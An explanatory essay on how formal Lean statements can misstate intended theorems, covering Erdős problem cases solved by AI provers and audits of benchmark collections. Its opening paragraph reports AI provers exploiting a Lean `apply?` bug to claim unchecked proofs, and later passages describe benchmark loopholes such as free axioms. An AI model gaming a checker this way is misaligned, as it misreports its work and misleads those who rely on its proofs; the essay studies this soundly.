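Ammanamanchi and colleagues expect provers trained this way to exploit any loophole that increases reward. Their evidence is a bug in older versions of Lean that let the tactic `apply?` report success when the kernel had checked no proof. At least three of the proofs that DeepSeek-Prover-V2's developers claimed for it relied on this bug. Three proofs are not many, and the fault was in the checking rather than in a statement, but a proof of a vacuous statement earns the same reward. *JURY-RL* (2026), a training method that uses Lean proofs as a signal, therefore adds a separate model to judge whether the Lean statement matches the problem, and instructs that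 model to ignore the proof.

### Proved and useful

Christian Szegedy saw this danger in *A Promising Path Towards Autoformalization and General Artificial Intelligence* (2019). He considers a system that generates several translations of a statement and tries to prove or refute each one until it finds one that is "correct, but not trivial". He admits that this notion is a bit fuzzy, and warns that a weak filter would let mistranslations into the training data, which would make later translations steadily worse. In the later version of the plan, in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, the criterion is instead that the statement be useful for proving others.

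Whether a statement helps prove other theorems is a better filter than whether it can itself be proved. For example, Rolle's theorem states that a smooth curve with the same height at both ends of an interval is level somewhere in between. The usual proof uses the curve's highest and lowest points, so it needs version A, and version C doesn't help. A vacuous lemma can't help with any proof, because its hypotheses can't be satisfied. If this filter rejected nine out of ten of the weakened statements in the Bayes example and kept all the faithful ones, 27 of the remaining 36 would be faithful, or 75% instead of 23%.

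A weakened statement can still be useful. A version of A that covers only closed intervals, not all compact sets, is enough for Rolle's theorem and much of elementary calculus. However, a strong prover may not need the lemma at all, so one would have to measure whether the lemma shortens the proof.

The filter helps least when nobody derives anything further from a result. This will often be true of a safety specification, because engineers prove it in order to rely on it.

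### What theorem is it?

In *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof*, the computer scientist Robert Pollack (1997) imagines that someone receives computer files said to contain a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The recipient should ask two separate questions, "Is it a theorem?" and "What theorem is it?" A small, trusted program can answer the first by checking each step of the proof. Pollack argues that no machine can answer the second, because doing so requires comparing the formal statement in the files with the informal statement of the theorem.

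A person therefore has to read something, though far less than the whole proof. Pollack lists any unproved assumptions, the formal statement, and the definitions it uses, directly or indirectly. The reader can skip every lemma that serves only the proof. Pollack thinks this is no harder than understanding the statement of an ordinary theorem. Confidence in the basic definitions would come from shared libraries that many mathematicians use, which describes Mathlib fairly well. *Asking the Right Question* (2026) argues for formal methods in AI oversight on the same basis. It calls a wrong statement with a valid proof "worse than no proof at all", but points out that checking a translation takes much less work than checking a long argument.

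How much a reader must check to confirm that a formal statement is the intended one depends on its definitions. Fermat's Last Theorem can be stated using only whole numbers, addition and powers. The Kepler conjecture, which states that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than a grocer's pyramid of oranges, took a team about 20 person-years to formalize. In *Proof Auditing Formalised Mathematics*, Adams reproduces the last line of the main part of that project. It states that two named assumptions imply `the_kepler_conjecture`, which is itself a name, so a reader has to look up its definition and then the definitions inside it. A mistake in any of them would mean that the team had proved something else, and Adams lists "the wrong formal statement" as a separate ground for doubt. In 2016 he found that the three largest formalizations of mathematical proofs had received little or no independent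 scrutiny.

People who write a proof may not notice that they are working with the wrong definition. *The formal verification of the ctm approach to forcing* (2022) describes a large set theory project whose members often typed in proofs they knew by heart and assumed that the definitions fitted their preconceptions. They concluded that intuition can guide someone through a proof even when its objects are not what that person thinks they are. Automation makes this worse because it proves steps without showing how, and it may use an inconsistency in the definitions that comes to light only much later. *A Qualitative Comparison of the Suitability of Four Theorem Provers* (2013) likewise warns that machine proofs may succeed for unintended reasons. According to *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust*, a post by experienced users of theorem provers, people very commonly define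 a concept wrongly in a way that makes the proof accidentally trivial.

The way a proof works can still be a clue that the statement is wrong. The proof of version C uses neither compactness nor continuity, which should surprise anyone who has seen the textbook proof. *Unit* (2026), which presents a new proof checker, makes such comparisons easier by putting a detailed informal proof next to the lemmas and definitions that the formal proof uses, though a person still has to compare the two.

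### Can the reader trust the screen?

Another difficulty, which Pollack noticed, is that the checker works on an internal data structure while the reader sees text printed by another part of the software. In *Pollack-inconsistency*, Wiedijk (2012) turned this into a test of whether a proof assistant can read back any formula it prints. *QED at Large* (2020) recounts that he showed all the proof assistants of the time failed to some extent, and that he outlined how their developers could fix this.

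Adams gives an example from the proof assistant HOL Light, which prints "there is" as `?` and "for every" as `!`. HOL Light accepts and displays this theorem about natural numbers:

```
|- ?x. !y. y = x
```

A HOL Light theorem can be trivially true but look false when printed. If its author names a variable `!y. y`, a theorem that some x equals that variable seems to state that some number x equals every number y, so that only one number exists. HOL Light also leaves out types when it prints, so the same line could be a genuine theorem about a type with a single element.

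Passing Wiedijk's test does not guarantee that the display is right. When Kubota praised the idea on the mailing list of the proof assistant Isabelle, Adams replied that a system could print "true" as "false" and "false" as "true", then swap them back when reading. Every formula would be read back correctly, but the person reading it would still be misled. The same objection applies to the cycle-consistency training in Szegedy's plan. *Just Type It in Isabelle!* (2026) develops a precise account of which type annotations Isabelle has to print for a term to be read back unchanged, because earlier work had offered only informal claims.

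### Expected consequences

One could reply that people can test a formal statement without settling what it means in the abstract. If F expresses the intended theorem, some things should follow from it and others should not. For example, Version A implies that a continuous function on the interval from 0 to 1 is bounded above. Version C does not help prove this, so it fails the test.

Mohammad and Sheikh build their method on this idea and explain why the tests have to run in both directions. Any F that is stronger than the intended claim has all the expected consequences, so version B passes every test of that kind. Catching B also requires checking for consequences that F should not have, such as a maximum on the empty set. They prove that if F and the intended claim agree on every test in a sufficiently rich set, the two are equivalent. But the proof assumes that the set contains a correct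 formal version of the claim, which is what the translator was trying to find.

A false statement can pass a limited number of tests. In one case from Mohammad and Sheikh, the original theorem says that a group homomorphism with trivial kernel is injective: if a structure-preserving map between groups sends only the identity to the identity, it never sends two elements to the same place. The AI translator wrote "monoid" for "group". A monoid is like a group, except that its elements need not have inverses, and the theorem is false for monoids. One counterexample maps the natural numbers, combined by addition, to the answers "no" and "yes", combined by "or". It sends 0 to "no" and every positive number to "yes". Only 0 goes to the identity, "no", but 1 and 2 both go to "yes". The method still classified the translation as faithful, which Mohammad and Sheikh explain as a difference of convention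 that no consequence could reveal. A single well-chosen test would have exposed the error, but the tests that were run did not include one.

In Mohammad and Sheikh's system an AI model also translates the tests, so a misreading of the theorem can recur in them.

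## Cases in which a proof settled the wrong statement

Thomas Bloom's website collects problems posed by Paul Erdős. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh et al., 2026) reports that the site listed 1,179 problems at the start of 2026, 483 of them solved. Contributors to *Formal Conjectures* have stated many of the site's problems in Lean, and AI systems now attempt them in bulk. Several times a system has returned a valid proof, and people have then noticed that the statement it proved was probably not the one Erdős had in mind. Erdős died in 1996, so in some of these cases people can only guess what he meant.

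### Proofs that were too easy

A covering system is a finite list of congruences such that every integer satisfies at least one of them. For example, every integer is 0 mod 2, 0 mod 3, 1 mod 4, 5 mod 6 or 7 mod 12. These moduli are all different, but some are even. Problem 7 asks whether a covering system can have moduli that are all different and all odd. One version submitted in Lean allowed the modulus 1. Every integer is 0 mod 1, and 1 is odd, so a single congruence settles that version in a one-line proof. The fix is to require every modulus to be greater than 1, a condition that mathematicians take for granted and the English question therefore leaves out.

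The informal question in problem 728 was itself flawed. The question is whether there are whole numbers a, b and n such that a!b! divides n!(a + b − n)!, where a! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to a. Both a and b must exceed εn, and a + b must exceed n + C log n. The first Lean version in *Formal Conjectures* was the question of whether such numbers exist for all positive ε and C, with no upper limit on a + b.

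This version has trivial solutions. If a = b = n, the divisibility condition only requires n!n! to divide itself. The sum 2n is greater than n + C log n once n is large enough, and a and b exceed εn whenever ε is less than 1. If ε is 1 or more, n = 1 and b = a + 1 give a solution for any a greater than ε. Log n is then 0, so the sum only has to exceed 1, and a!(a + 1)! always divides (2a)! (the quotient is a Catalan number).

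The repaired version also requires a + b < n + C′ log n, for every C′ greater than C, and makes the claim only for sufficiently small ε. The upper bound rules out both tricks, because a + b can now exceed n by at most a constant multiple of log n. It also requires ε to be small, because two numbers can't both exceed 0.6n if their sum is barely more than n.

People on the website's forum worked out this version, and Tao was careful to write that AI had solved the problem in its spirit, "as reconstructed by the Erdos problem website community". According to *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026), Kevin Barreto announced a proof from Aristotle, Harmonic's prover, on January 4, 2026. After further exchanges with GPT-5.2 Pro, Aristotle produced a new formal proof on January 6. Nobody found an earlier solution, which Tao attributes partly to the poor original wording. Carl Pomerance soon showed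 that the methods of one of his own older papers also solve the problem.

### The two versions of problem 124

Aristotle had made news with problem 124 a few weeks earlier, but accounts of what it proved seem to conflict. *Formal Conjectures* reports that the Lean statement contained an unintended extra hypothesis, which the proof did not use. Terence Tao, quoted in Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle*, said that Erdős had omitted a key hypothesis and that Aristotle solved a weaker version of the problem.

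The problem is about sums of powers. Choose some bases, each at least 3, and list all their powers. For the bases 3, 4 and 7 the list begins 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16. Suppose that the fractions 1/(d − 1), one for each base d, add up to at least 1, as they do here, since 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. Is every sufficiently large whole number a sum of entries from the list, with each entry used at most once? In Lean, one can state a slightly stronger version, covering every whole number, like this:

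```
theorem erdos_124_easy (r : ℕ) (d : Fin r → ℕ) (hd : ∀ i, 3 ≤ d i)
    (hsum : 1 ≤ ∑ i, (1 : ℚ) / (d i - 1)) (n : ℕ) :
    ∃ a : Fin r → ℕ,
      (∀ i, (Nat.digits (d i) (a i)).toFinset ⊆ {0, 1}) ∧ n = ∑ i, a i
```

Here `a i` is the part of the sum that comes from base number i. Its digits in that base are all 0 or 1, so it uses each power at most once.

The answer is yes, and the proof is short. By Brown's criterion, if sums of some of the powers, each used at most once, give every whole number up to their total S, then adding a power no larger than S + 1 gives every whole number up to the new total. Suppose the powers are added in order of size, and let x be the next one. For each base d, the powers already added are 1, d, d² and so on, and the next unused power is at least x, so those already added sum to at least (x − 1)/(d − 1). The fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1, so summing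 over all the bases gives a total S of at least x − 1. Then x is at most S + 1, as the criterion requires, and the sums include every whole number.

In the 1996 paper by Burr, Erdős, Graham and Li, sums may use only powers with exponents of at least some k ≥ 1, and the bases may have no common factor. The restriction on exponents excludes the powers equal to 1, and the argument fails without them. For bases 3, 4 and 7, the available powers are 3, 4, 7, 9, 16 and so on. Using each power at most once, they cannot sum to 1, 2, 5 or 6, and whether they can sum to every sufficiently large integer is a much harder question. Erdős left out the restriction on exponents in two later problem collections. Dropping a hypothesis usually makes a theorem stronger, but dropping this one makes the statement easier to prove because it allows more powers in the sums.

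Both accounts are therefore right, but about different texts. The omission was in two of Erdős's own papers, and it made the problem easy. The extra hypothesis was in the Lean file and did no harm, because the proof never used it and so also proves the theorem without it. Boris Alexeev, who ran Aristotle on the problem, described the result as a faithful formalization of "(a strengthening of) the conjecture stated on this page". He meant the page on Bloom's website, which stated the easy version, so his description is consistent with both accounts.

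Nguyễn (2025) opened the thread *Erdos 124 AI Solution* on the Lean community's chat, where Kevin Buzzard asked for somebody who knew the problem to check the statement "before everyone goes crazy". Bloom answered a few hours later that the proof was correct, but that it solved the easier of two versions Erdős had asked. He suspected that Erdős might have miswritten the problem, but called this pure speculation. The 1996 paper does not mention the easy argument, which Bloom took as weak evidence that its four authors had overlooked it. If they had, Erdős may have meant to ask the easy question.

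### Conditions that only formalization brought out

Problem 978 concerns a polynomial f of degree k with integer coefficients that is irreducible, meaning it does not factor into simpler ones. The original question was whether there are infinitely many n for which f(n) is (k − 2)-power-free, meaning that f(n) is not divisible by p^(k−2) for any prime p. According to *Formal Conjectures*, several attempts to write this in Lean showed that the question needed more hypotheses. The refined wording requires that k be greater than 3 and not a power of two, and that for every prime p there be some n for which p^(k−2) does not divide f(n).

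Two small examples show why. When k = 3, a 1-power-free number is one that no prime divides, so f(n) would have to be 1 or −1, which happens for at most six integers n when f is cubic. The condition on primes matters when k = 6. The product of six consecutive integers is always divisible by 16, because it is divisible by 720. Adding a suitable multiple of 16 to n(n + 1)(n + 2)(n + 3)(n + 4)(n + 5) gives an irreducible polynomial whose values are all still divisible by 2⁴, so none is 4-power-free.

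Formalizing problem 978 improved the informal question. A Lean statement covers every degree and polynomial it mentions, including those a human reader would ignore, so the writer has to think about them.

Formalization can also introduce an error into a sound question. Problem 480 is whether every infinite sequence x₁, x₂, … of numbers between 0 and 1 satisfies |xₘ₊ₙ − xₘ| ≤ 1/(√5·n) for infinitely many pairs m, n. The Lean version had a mistake in one of the variables, and the mathematician John Baez reports that Aristotle used it to give a trivial proof. Even allowing n to be 0 would make the statement trivial, because Lean defines division by 0 as 0, so both sides would be 0 for every m.

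### Nine solved statements, seven problems

These cases were found one at a time, but Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, ran one system on every Erdős statement then in *Formal Conjectures*. The system, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus, uses language models to write Lean proofs and revise them in response to Lean's error messages. It solved 9 of 353 statements for a few hundred dollars each. After each success, experts on the team checked whether the Lean statement captured the original conjecture.

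Adamczewski and Bloom later found that the nine results concerned seven problems and unambiguously resolved only four of them. Some problems have several parts, and some statements in the collection are variants from the commentary on a problem.

| Problem | What AlphaProof Nexus settled | Status of the problem in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 125, 152, 846 | The main question | Resolved |
| 26 | A weaker variant, which it disproved | Resolved |
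| 741 | Both parts, the first under two of three readings of "density" | Marked as solved |
| 12 | Two of three parts | Open |
| 138 | A variant that Erdős also posed | Open |

In Problem 26, the system disproved a weakened version of the original statement. If the weaker version is false, the original must be false too, so the disproof established more than the problem asked for. The value of a result on a weakened statement therefore depends on whether the system proved or disproved it.

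The word "density" caused trouble in two of the problems. It describes what share of the whole numbers belongs to a set. The natural density is the limit of the set's share of the numbers up to N as N grows, but this limit may not exist. For example, 91% of the numbers up to 999 have an odd number of digits, but only 9% of the numbers up to 9,999 do, and the share keeps swinging between these values as N grows. The set of numbers with an odd number of digits therefore has an upper density of about 91%, a lower density of about 9%, and no natural density.

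The first part of problem 741 concerns a set A for which A + A, the set of all sums of two members of A, has positive density. The question is whether A can always be split into two parts, A₁ and A₂, so that A₁ + A₁ and A₂ + A₂ both have positive density. AlphaProof Nexus first disproved this for natural density. After the team changed "density" to "upper density", the system proved it. Adamczewski and Bloom report that the question remains open for lower density.

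One English sentence has led to three Lean statements, of which one has been disproved, one has been proved and one remains open. All three could be careful translations, and reading the Lean more closely would not show which one Erdős intended.

Tsoukalas and colleagues amended problem 125 in the same way, from natural to lower density. The problem concerns the set of sums a + b, where a has only the digits 0 and 1 in base 3 and b has only the digits 0 and 1 in base 4. AlphaProof Nexus again settled the amended version, proving that this set has lower density zero. Adamczewski and Bloom count the problem among the four clear successes, even though its statement needed correcting.

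An author's intention is easier to establish when the author is alive. Problem 57 on Ben Green's list of 100 open problems asks whether two spaces of functions on an abelian group coincide. AlphaProof Nexus solved the version in which the functions take real values. The team learned only from a personal message from Green that he had meant complex values, so the proof was valid but settled a statement he had not intended. The system could not immediately solve the complex version, but a numerical search suggested a counterexample on a group with three elements, and AlphaProof Nexus proved that it works.

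### Misreadings without formalization

It would be easy to blame Lean for all this. The study by Feng and colleagues suggests otherwise, because it used no formal language. In December 2025 they ran Aletheia, a Google DeepMind research agent that writes and checks proofs in ordinary mathematical prose, on the 700 problems that Bloom's website then marked as open. Aletheia's own verifier passed 212 answers as potentially correct, and mathematicians went through them. They set aside 12 as ambiguous, for example because the question was open-ended, and graded the other 200:

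| Grade | Answers | Share of the 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Correct, but for a question Erdős did not intend | 50 | 25% |
| Correct, and for the intended question | 13 | 6.5% |

Therefore, 50 of the 63 correct answers (79%) addressed questions nobody had meant to ask. Feng and colleagues describe these 50 as "technically valid but mathematically meaningless", and many were trivial.

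Most of the misreadings involved conventions. Aletheia had not received the definitions on Bloom's website, and it often picked another legitimate meaning of a technical term, such as "convolution". Term n of the convolution of two sequences is a sum of products, each multiplying a term from one sequence by a term from the other. In additive convolution the positions of the two terms add up to n, and in Dirichlet convolution they multiply to n. A theorem about one may be trivial or false for the other. In some other cases, the website or Erdős himself had miscopied a problem or left something out.

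The 79% is not an estimate of how often mathematicians misformalize, because supplying the website's definitions might have prevented many of the misreadings, and because misreadings that make a problem easier are more likely to end in a proof. The study does show that a system working in ordinary language can answer the wrong question on a large scale. A formal statement would at least have specified the kind of convolution before the search began, so a reviewer could have seen it.

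Feng and colleagues are more pessimistic, writing that formal verification cannot help with misinterpreted problems. This is true of checking a proof, which doesn't test whether the problem was interpreted correctly. But writing the formal statement can help, as with problem 978, and so can running a prover on it, since AlphaProof Nexus's proofs prompted the corrections to problems 125 and 741.

One of their cases took outside experts to resolve. Problem 75 concerns infinite graphs, which consist of points and links between them. A graph's chromatic number is the smallest number of colours that will colour its points so that linked points always differ. A stronger version of the problem asks for a graph whose chromatic number is ℵ₁, the smallest uncountable infinity, such that any n of its points include at least some fixed fraction of n with no links among them. Another DeepMind model found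 such a graph, with a fraction of one quarter. (The team had to repair a step by assuming the continuum hypothesis.)

The experts explained that the graph should also have only ℵ₁ points, but the model's graph has more. The website had copied the question accurately from a 1995 paper in which Erdős omitted this condition, although he had stated the problem correctly in two other papers. The model's argument is also essentially in one of those two, a 1982 paper with Hajnal and Szemerédi. Erdős would hardly have posed as an open problem in 1995 something he had published 13 years earlier. The evidence about his intention is strong here, unlike in problem 124.

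Of the 13 remaining answers, eight matched solutions already in the literature and only five seemed new. An earlier count had put the new ones at nine, and *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) credits Aletheia with four. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) cautions against reading 13 out of 700 as a success rate, because the 13 include both new and old solutions and because nobody had established that all 700 problems were open. Feng and colleagues found that the hardest part of the work was determining whether a solution was already known and whether it addressed the intended problem, which took longer than checking the proofs.

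### Statements written in advance

Some of the most famous results of 2026 raised no such doubts. In three cases, a formal proof established a statement that was already in *Formal Conjectures* when the result was announced.

The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps from n-dimensional space to itself whose coordinates are polynomials. The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a map stretches volume near each point. According to the conjecture, if this determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, the map has an inverse that is also given by polynomials. On July 19 Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample in three dimensions and credited Claude Fable 5 with finding it. Trust in this result hardly depends on the formal statement, because any counterexample over the complex numbers sends two different points to the same place. A sceptic can compute the determinant and evaluate the map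 at those two points without reading any Lean.

The Hopf problem asks whether the six-dimensional sphere has a complex structure, a covering by patches of complex coordinates that fit together properly. Alpöge announced that it does, and Alexeev produced a formal proof of the existing statement. A reader must take more on trust in this case because the statement relies on formal definitions of spheres and complex manifolds. But those definitions were not written for this proof, and other people use them for other purposes.

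The third case, OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, needs more explanation, because many mathematicians had hoped for a different theorem. The equations describe how the velocity and pressure of a viscous fluid change. The official description of the Millennium Prize problem, by Charles Fefferman, accepts a proof of any one of four statements:

| | In all of space | In a periodic setting |
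|---|---|---|
| With no outside force, every smooth starting flow stays smooth for ever | A | B |
| For some smooth starting flow and some smooth outside force, no smooth solution lasts for ever | C | D |

OpenAI proved C and D. Fefferman had offered the four alternatives to give solvers reasonable leeway while keeping the heart of the problem. A proof that flow always stays smooth need only cover fluids with no external force, while a proof that smooth flow can break down may include one. This makes both directions easier to prove, but it also means that C is not the negation of A. Smooth flow could break down under some specially designed force and still stay smooth forever whenever no force acts, in which case A and C would both be true.

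Many mathematicians therefore wanted to know whether a fluid can develop a singularity without an outside force. When the prover can choose the force, it may be largely responsible for the singularity. Terence Tao (November 2026), in "Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...", reported that on November 20 Tristan Buckmaster and Alpöge had released a proof of breakdown with no outside force. They relied heavily on AI, and their proof also has a computer-checkable version. Their result contradicts the corresponding statement in the top row. It also implies the statement below that one, because a force of zero is a smooth force. The converse does not hold, so OpenAI's result had left the unforced question open.

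OpenAI's formal statement matched the official Navier–Stokes problem, so it was not a misformalization. The official problem deliberately allowed an external force, though many people cared only about the case without one. A reader who knew only that a machine had checked a solution to the problem could easily have believed that the unforced case was settled.

A statement written before its proof can still be wrong. The Lean versions of problems 124 and 728 were also in *Formal Conjectures* before Aristotle's proofs appeared. The three famous problems had other advantages, including textbook definitions and an informal wording that specialists had discussed for decades. By contrast, Bloom says he wrote problem 124 on his website and moved on.

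### A selected sample

People usually notice a misformalization because its proof looks too short. A wrong statement that is as hard to prove as the right one, or a weakened statement with a long, plausible proof, may remain in a collection unnoticed for years. The known cases therefore probably overrepresent blatant errors, such as the modulus 1 in problem 7, relative to subtle ones.

These cases also misrepresent where most errors come from. In problems 75, 124, 728 and 978 the fault was in the informal text, but *Formal Conjectures* reports that most of the errors its contributors have fixed came from the translation into Lean. Mistakes by Erdős are more interesting to write about than misplaced brackets, and they take longer to resolve.

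Case reports also rarely give the number of problems attempted. Adamczewski and Bloom quote Tao's complaint that in AI mathematics "successes are announced and failures are not", and the same selective reporting applies to faulty statements. Tsoukalas and colleagues and Feng and colleagues report how many problems they tried, so their studies are more informative than the single cases. Even so, AlphaProof Nexus left 344 of its 353 statements unsolved, and its failure to prove them does not show that they were formalized correctly.

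Erdős problems also get unusual scrutiny. They have a dedicated website with an active forum, and they are elementary enough for many people to follow. A lemma in a specialised field, or a requirement in a company's software, has far fewer readers, so more of its errors could go unnoticed, but these cases can't show how many. To estimate how common misformalization is, somebody has to examine statements chosen without regard to whether anyone has proved them.

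## Audits of published collections of formal statements

Three groups published such audits in 2026. The collections ranged from exercises that language models had translated to research theorems that specialists had formalized by hand. The groups also differed in how thoroughly they searched for mistakes, which affects the error rates they found at least as much as who wrote the statements.

### The collections and the searches

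Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checkers over five benchmarks, sets of problems on which developers test AI provers. miniF2F contains 488 olympiad-style problems, ProofNet 371 undergraduate exercises, FormalMath 5,560 problems from school and university mathematics, CombiBench 100 problems in combinatorics, and ProverBench 325 problems, mostly from textbooks and tutorials. According to the audit, language models translated most benchmarks of this type into Lean. People also adapt benchmarks to newer releases of Lean, correct some errors and republish them, so several versions of miniF2F are in circulation, and researchers often don't report which one they used. The audit covered 13 versions of the five benchmarks, with 10,318 statements in total.

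Each checker looks for a pattern that often causes trouble. For example, when the subtraction checker finds a − b between natural numbers, it tries to prove from the theorem's hypotheses that b is at most a, which would make the subtraction safe, and issues a warning if it fails. Other checkers do the same for division by zero and for square roots of negative numbers, which Lean also sets to 0. Two checkers look for a certificate, a formal proof that something is wrong with the statement. One searches small values, such as the whole numbers from −10 to 10, for a counterexample, and the other tries to derive a contradiction from the hypotheses.

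*Formal Conjectures* relies on its contributors to find errors. Anyone can propose a correction as a pull request, which changes the shared files once a maintainer merges it, and Google DeepMind's *Ways to contribute* describes such corrections as especially welcome. AI systems' proofs and disproofs have prompted some corrections. The project classified 291 corrected misformalizations by cause. It also drew 100 statements at random for a test, excluding open research problems, and froze their wording so that every prover is tested on the same statements. Corrections to the frozen statements have to wait for the next version of the test.

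The most careful collection is AnnalsChallenge. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (Browning, Ledvinka et al., 2026) describes how a team based mainly at Imperial College London spent ten months formalizing the main theorems of 50 papers from the Annals, a leading pure mathematics journal. They wrote each statement by hand, then reviewed it for wrong edge cases, missing hypotheses and misreadings of the paper. When a theorem's intended meaning was unclear, they asked its authors. After this review, they ran AI audits on every file, first with Claude Fable 5, then GPT 5.6 Sol, then Claude Fable 5 again. They prompted the models to look for subtle errors in the theorem or its definitions, and suggested looking for an unexpectedly simple proof or disproof, which would expose a wrong statement.

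### Kinds of fault

Ammanamanchi and colleagues classify faults by where they enter a benchmark. Four of their categories concern the translation into Lean. A specification error leaves out something that the problem requires, as in this version of a ProofNet exercise:

```
theorem order_312 {G : Type*} [Group G] [Fintype G]
    (h : Fintype.card G = 312) :
    ∃ (p : ℕ) (P : Sylow p G), P.Normal
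```

The exercise is to show that a group with 312 elements has a normal Sylow p-subgroup for some prime p that divides 312. (A Sylow p-subgroup is a subgroup whose size is the largest possible power of p.) The intended solution is p = 13. But the Lean version does not require p to be prime, so a prover can choose p = 1. The subgroup containing only the identity then qualifies, and it is normal in every group, so the proof doesn't depend on the group having 312 elements.

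A formalization error misstates something that the problem does say. One olympiad problem in FormalMath concerns numbers a₁ < a₂ < … < aₙ and adds the convention that aₙ₊₁ is another name for a₁, so that the list closes into a circle. The Lean version begins like this:

```
theorem cyclic {n : ℕ} (a : Fin (n + 1) → ℝ)
    (inc : StrictMono a) (closed : a n = a 0) : ...
```

`StrictMono` requires the whole list, including the extra number at the end, to be strictly increasing, but the next hypothesis makes that last number equal to the first. No list of two or more numbers can satisfy both hypotheses, so the theorem is vacuous in every case that matters.

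Errors of domain and definition use the wrong type of number or the wrong concept from the library. The smallest whole number n with 1/2 < n/9 is 5, and one benchmark states this as follows:

```
theorem least_n : IsLeast {n | 1 / 2 < n / 9} 5
```

The statement doesn't specify fractions, so Lean treats all the numbers as natural numbers and discards remainders in division. Then 1/2 is 0 and n/9 is greater than 0 only when n is at least 9, so the statement is false.

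The last of the four categories covers Lean's conventions for arithmetic. Its boundary with the previous one is thin, because choosing the right type of number often removes the problem. A FormalMath exercise compares the numbers of the form m² + 1 with those of the form k² − 4k + 5, where m and k are positive:

```
theorem compare_sets :
    {x : ℕ | ∃ m > 0, x = m ^ 2 + 1} ⊂
    {x : ℕ | ∃ k > 0, x = k ^ 2 - 4 * k + 5}
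```

In ordinary arithmetic, the first set is 2, 5, 10, 17 and so on, and the second contains these numbers and 1. In Lean, k² − 4k is 0 for k = 1, 2, 3 and 4, so the second set starts at 5 and no longer contains 2. The second set is now contained in the first, but the first is not contained in the second.

The remaining categories concern how people run and maintain a benchmark. An evaluation loophole lets a prover score without solving the problem. For example, some benchmark files contain a line such as

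```
axiom helper {a : ℝ} (h : -1 < a) : -1 < -a / (1 + a)
```

which asserts a fact without proof. This particular fact is true, since the right-hand side equals −1 + 1/(1 + a). However, a prover can cite it for free, even if proving it was the whole exercise.

Maintenance faults include changes in Lean's library and mistakes in the original problem. One ProverBench problem gives the integer solutions of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy by the formula x + u√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ, where u stands for y − 2x. The formula has x and u the wrong way round, as one can see by substituting y = u + 2x, which turns the equation into u² − 3x² = 1. A perfect translation would still be wrong. The actual translation has a further fault:

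```
theorem pell (x y u : ℤ) (n : ℕ) :
    x ^ 2 + y ^ 2 - 1 = 4 * x * y → x + u * √3 = (2 + √3) ^ n
```

It never mentions that u is y − 2x, so u can be any integer.

These examples show what can go wrong but not how often each kind occurs. The classification in *Formal Conjectures* gives counts, though its categories are different:

| Cause | Fixes | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation of what the text says | 140 | 48% | A theorem claims that a certain graph exists on any given set of points, however small, when the text lets one choose the set |
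| Missed feature of Lean | 103 | 35% | A definition overlooks the zero coefficients of a polynomial |
| Unstated convention in the text | 23 | 8% | The text means "for all sufficiently large N" but doesn't say so |
| Error in reporting an earlier source | 15 | 5% | A later paper drops a condition |
| Misreading of Lean's syntax | 9 | 3% | A bracket is in the wrong place |
| Mathematical error in the text | 1 | 0.3% | The text omits an upper bound that the problem needs |

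About 87% of the corrected errors arose in translation, a category that includes misrepresentation, missed features and syntax. The largest group has little to do with Lean, since dropping a hypothesis or choosing the wrong quantifier is possible in any formal language. Better knowledge of Lean's arithmetic would therefore have prevented only a minority of the errors.

The polynomial example shows that even a simple definition can be hard to formalize. A contributor defined a polynomial with odd coefficients as one in which the coefficient of every power of x is odd. In Lean, a polynomial has a coefficient for every power, and those above its degree are 0, which is even, so no polynomial met the definition. One repair required only the nonzero coefficients to be odd, but that admitted x² + 1, in which the coefficient of x is 0. A later repair requires every coefficient up to the degree to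 be odd.

A question from Ben Green's list shows how a formal statement can miss an unstated convention. Suppose A and B are sets of whole numbers from 1 to N, each with at least N^0.49 members. The question is whether some sum of a member of A and a member of B must be composite. Mathematicians understand this as a question about large N, but the Lean version also covered N = 1, where A and B can only be {1} and the only sum is 2, a prime. A prover could therefore have answered "no" without addressing large N.

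### How many statements are wrong

The checkers produced 4,833 findings on 10,318 benchmark statements. One statement can set off several checkers, and the 13 benchmark versions overlap heavily, so these totals do not mean that nearly half of the statements are faulty. For example, FormalMath Lite is a selection from FormalMath, and two versions of miniF2F contain the same statements, divided differently into training and test sets.

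Most findings are also only warnings. Ammanamanchi and colleagues examined 55 warnings from ProverBench by hand and found that in 13 of them a hypothesis or definition ruled out the problem in a form the checker had not recognised. The number of warnings is a poor measure of how many faults a collection contains. Between an early release of one version of miniF2F and the current one, the maintainer corrected some statements and the number of certified faults fell from 13 to 6, but the total number of findings rose from 79 to 135.

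The 398 findings with a machine-checked certificate are more reliable (one passage of the paper gives 399). But half of them, 199, are axioms in ProverBench, and an axiom like `helper` does not make a statement unfaithful. Another 79 are counterexamples. The remaining 120 are presumably mostly vacuous theorems, the other fault the checkers can certify. Counting each benchmark once and excluding the axioms leaves about 160 certified faults among some 6,800 statements, or a little over 2%. This is a minimum, since the checkers certify only the most blatant faults. They would not flag `order_312`, because it is true, its hypothesis can hold, and it contains no risky arithmetic.

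The frozen sample from *Formal Conjectures* is the closest of the three to a proper estimate because its statements were chosen at random. At least 14 of the 100 were unfaithful. The share in the whole pool could plausibly be anywhere between 8% and 22%, and undiscovered errors would raise it. The pool was also easier than the collection's name suggests, since it excluded open conjectures, and 43 of the 100 statements were tests of definitions or basic facts about them, most of which already have proofs. If all 14 errors were among the other 57 statements, about a quarter of those were unfaithful.

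Browning and colleagues cite another figure for the same collection. By October 2, 2026, its maintainers had merged 511 misformalization fixes, far more than the 291 in the classification. Part of the difference is probably a matter of dates. The classification appears alongside an inventory of 2,615 statements, and Browning and colleagues counted 3,604 in October. (The November edition of the paper gives 7,559, so the collection either grew very quickly or the counts follow different rules.)

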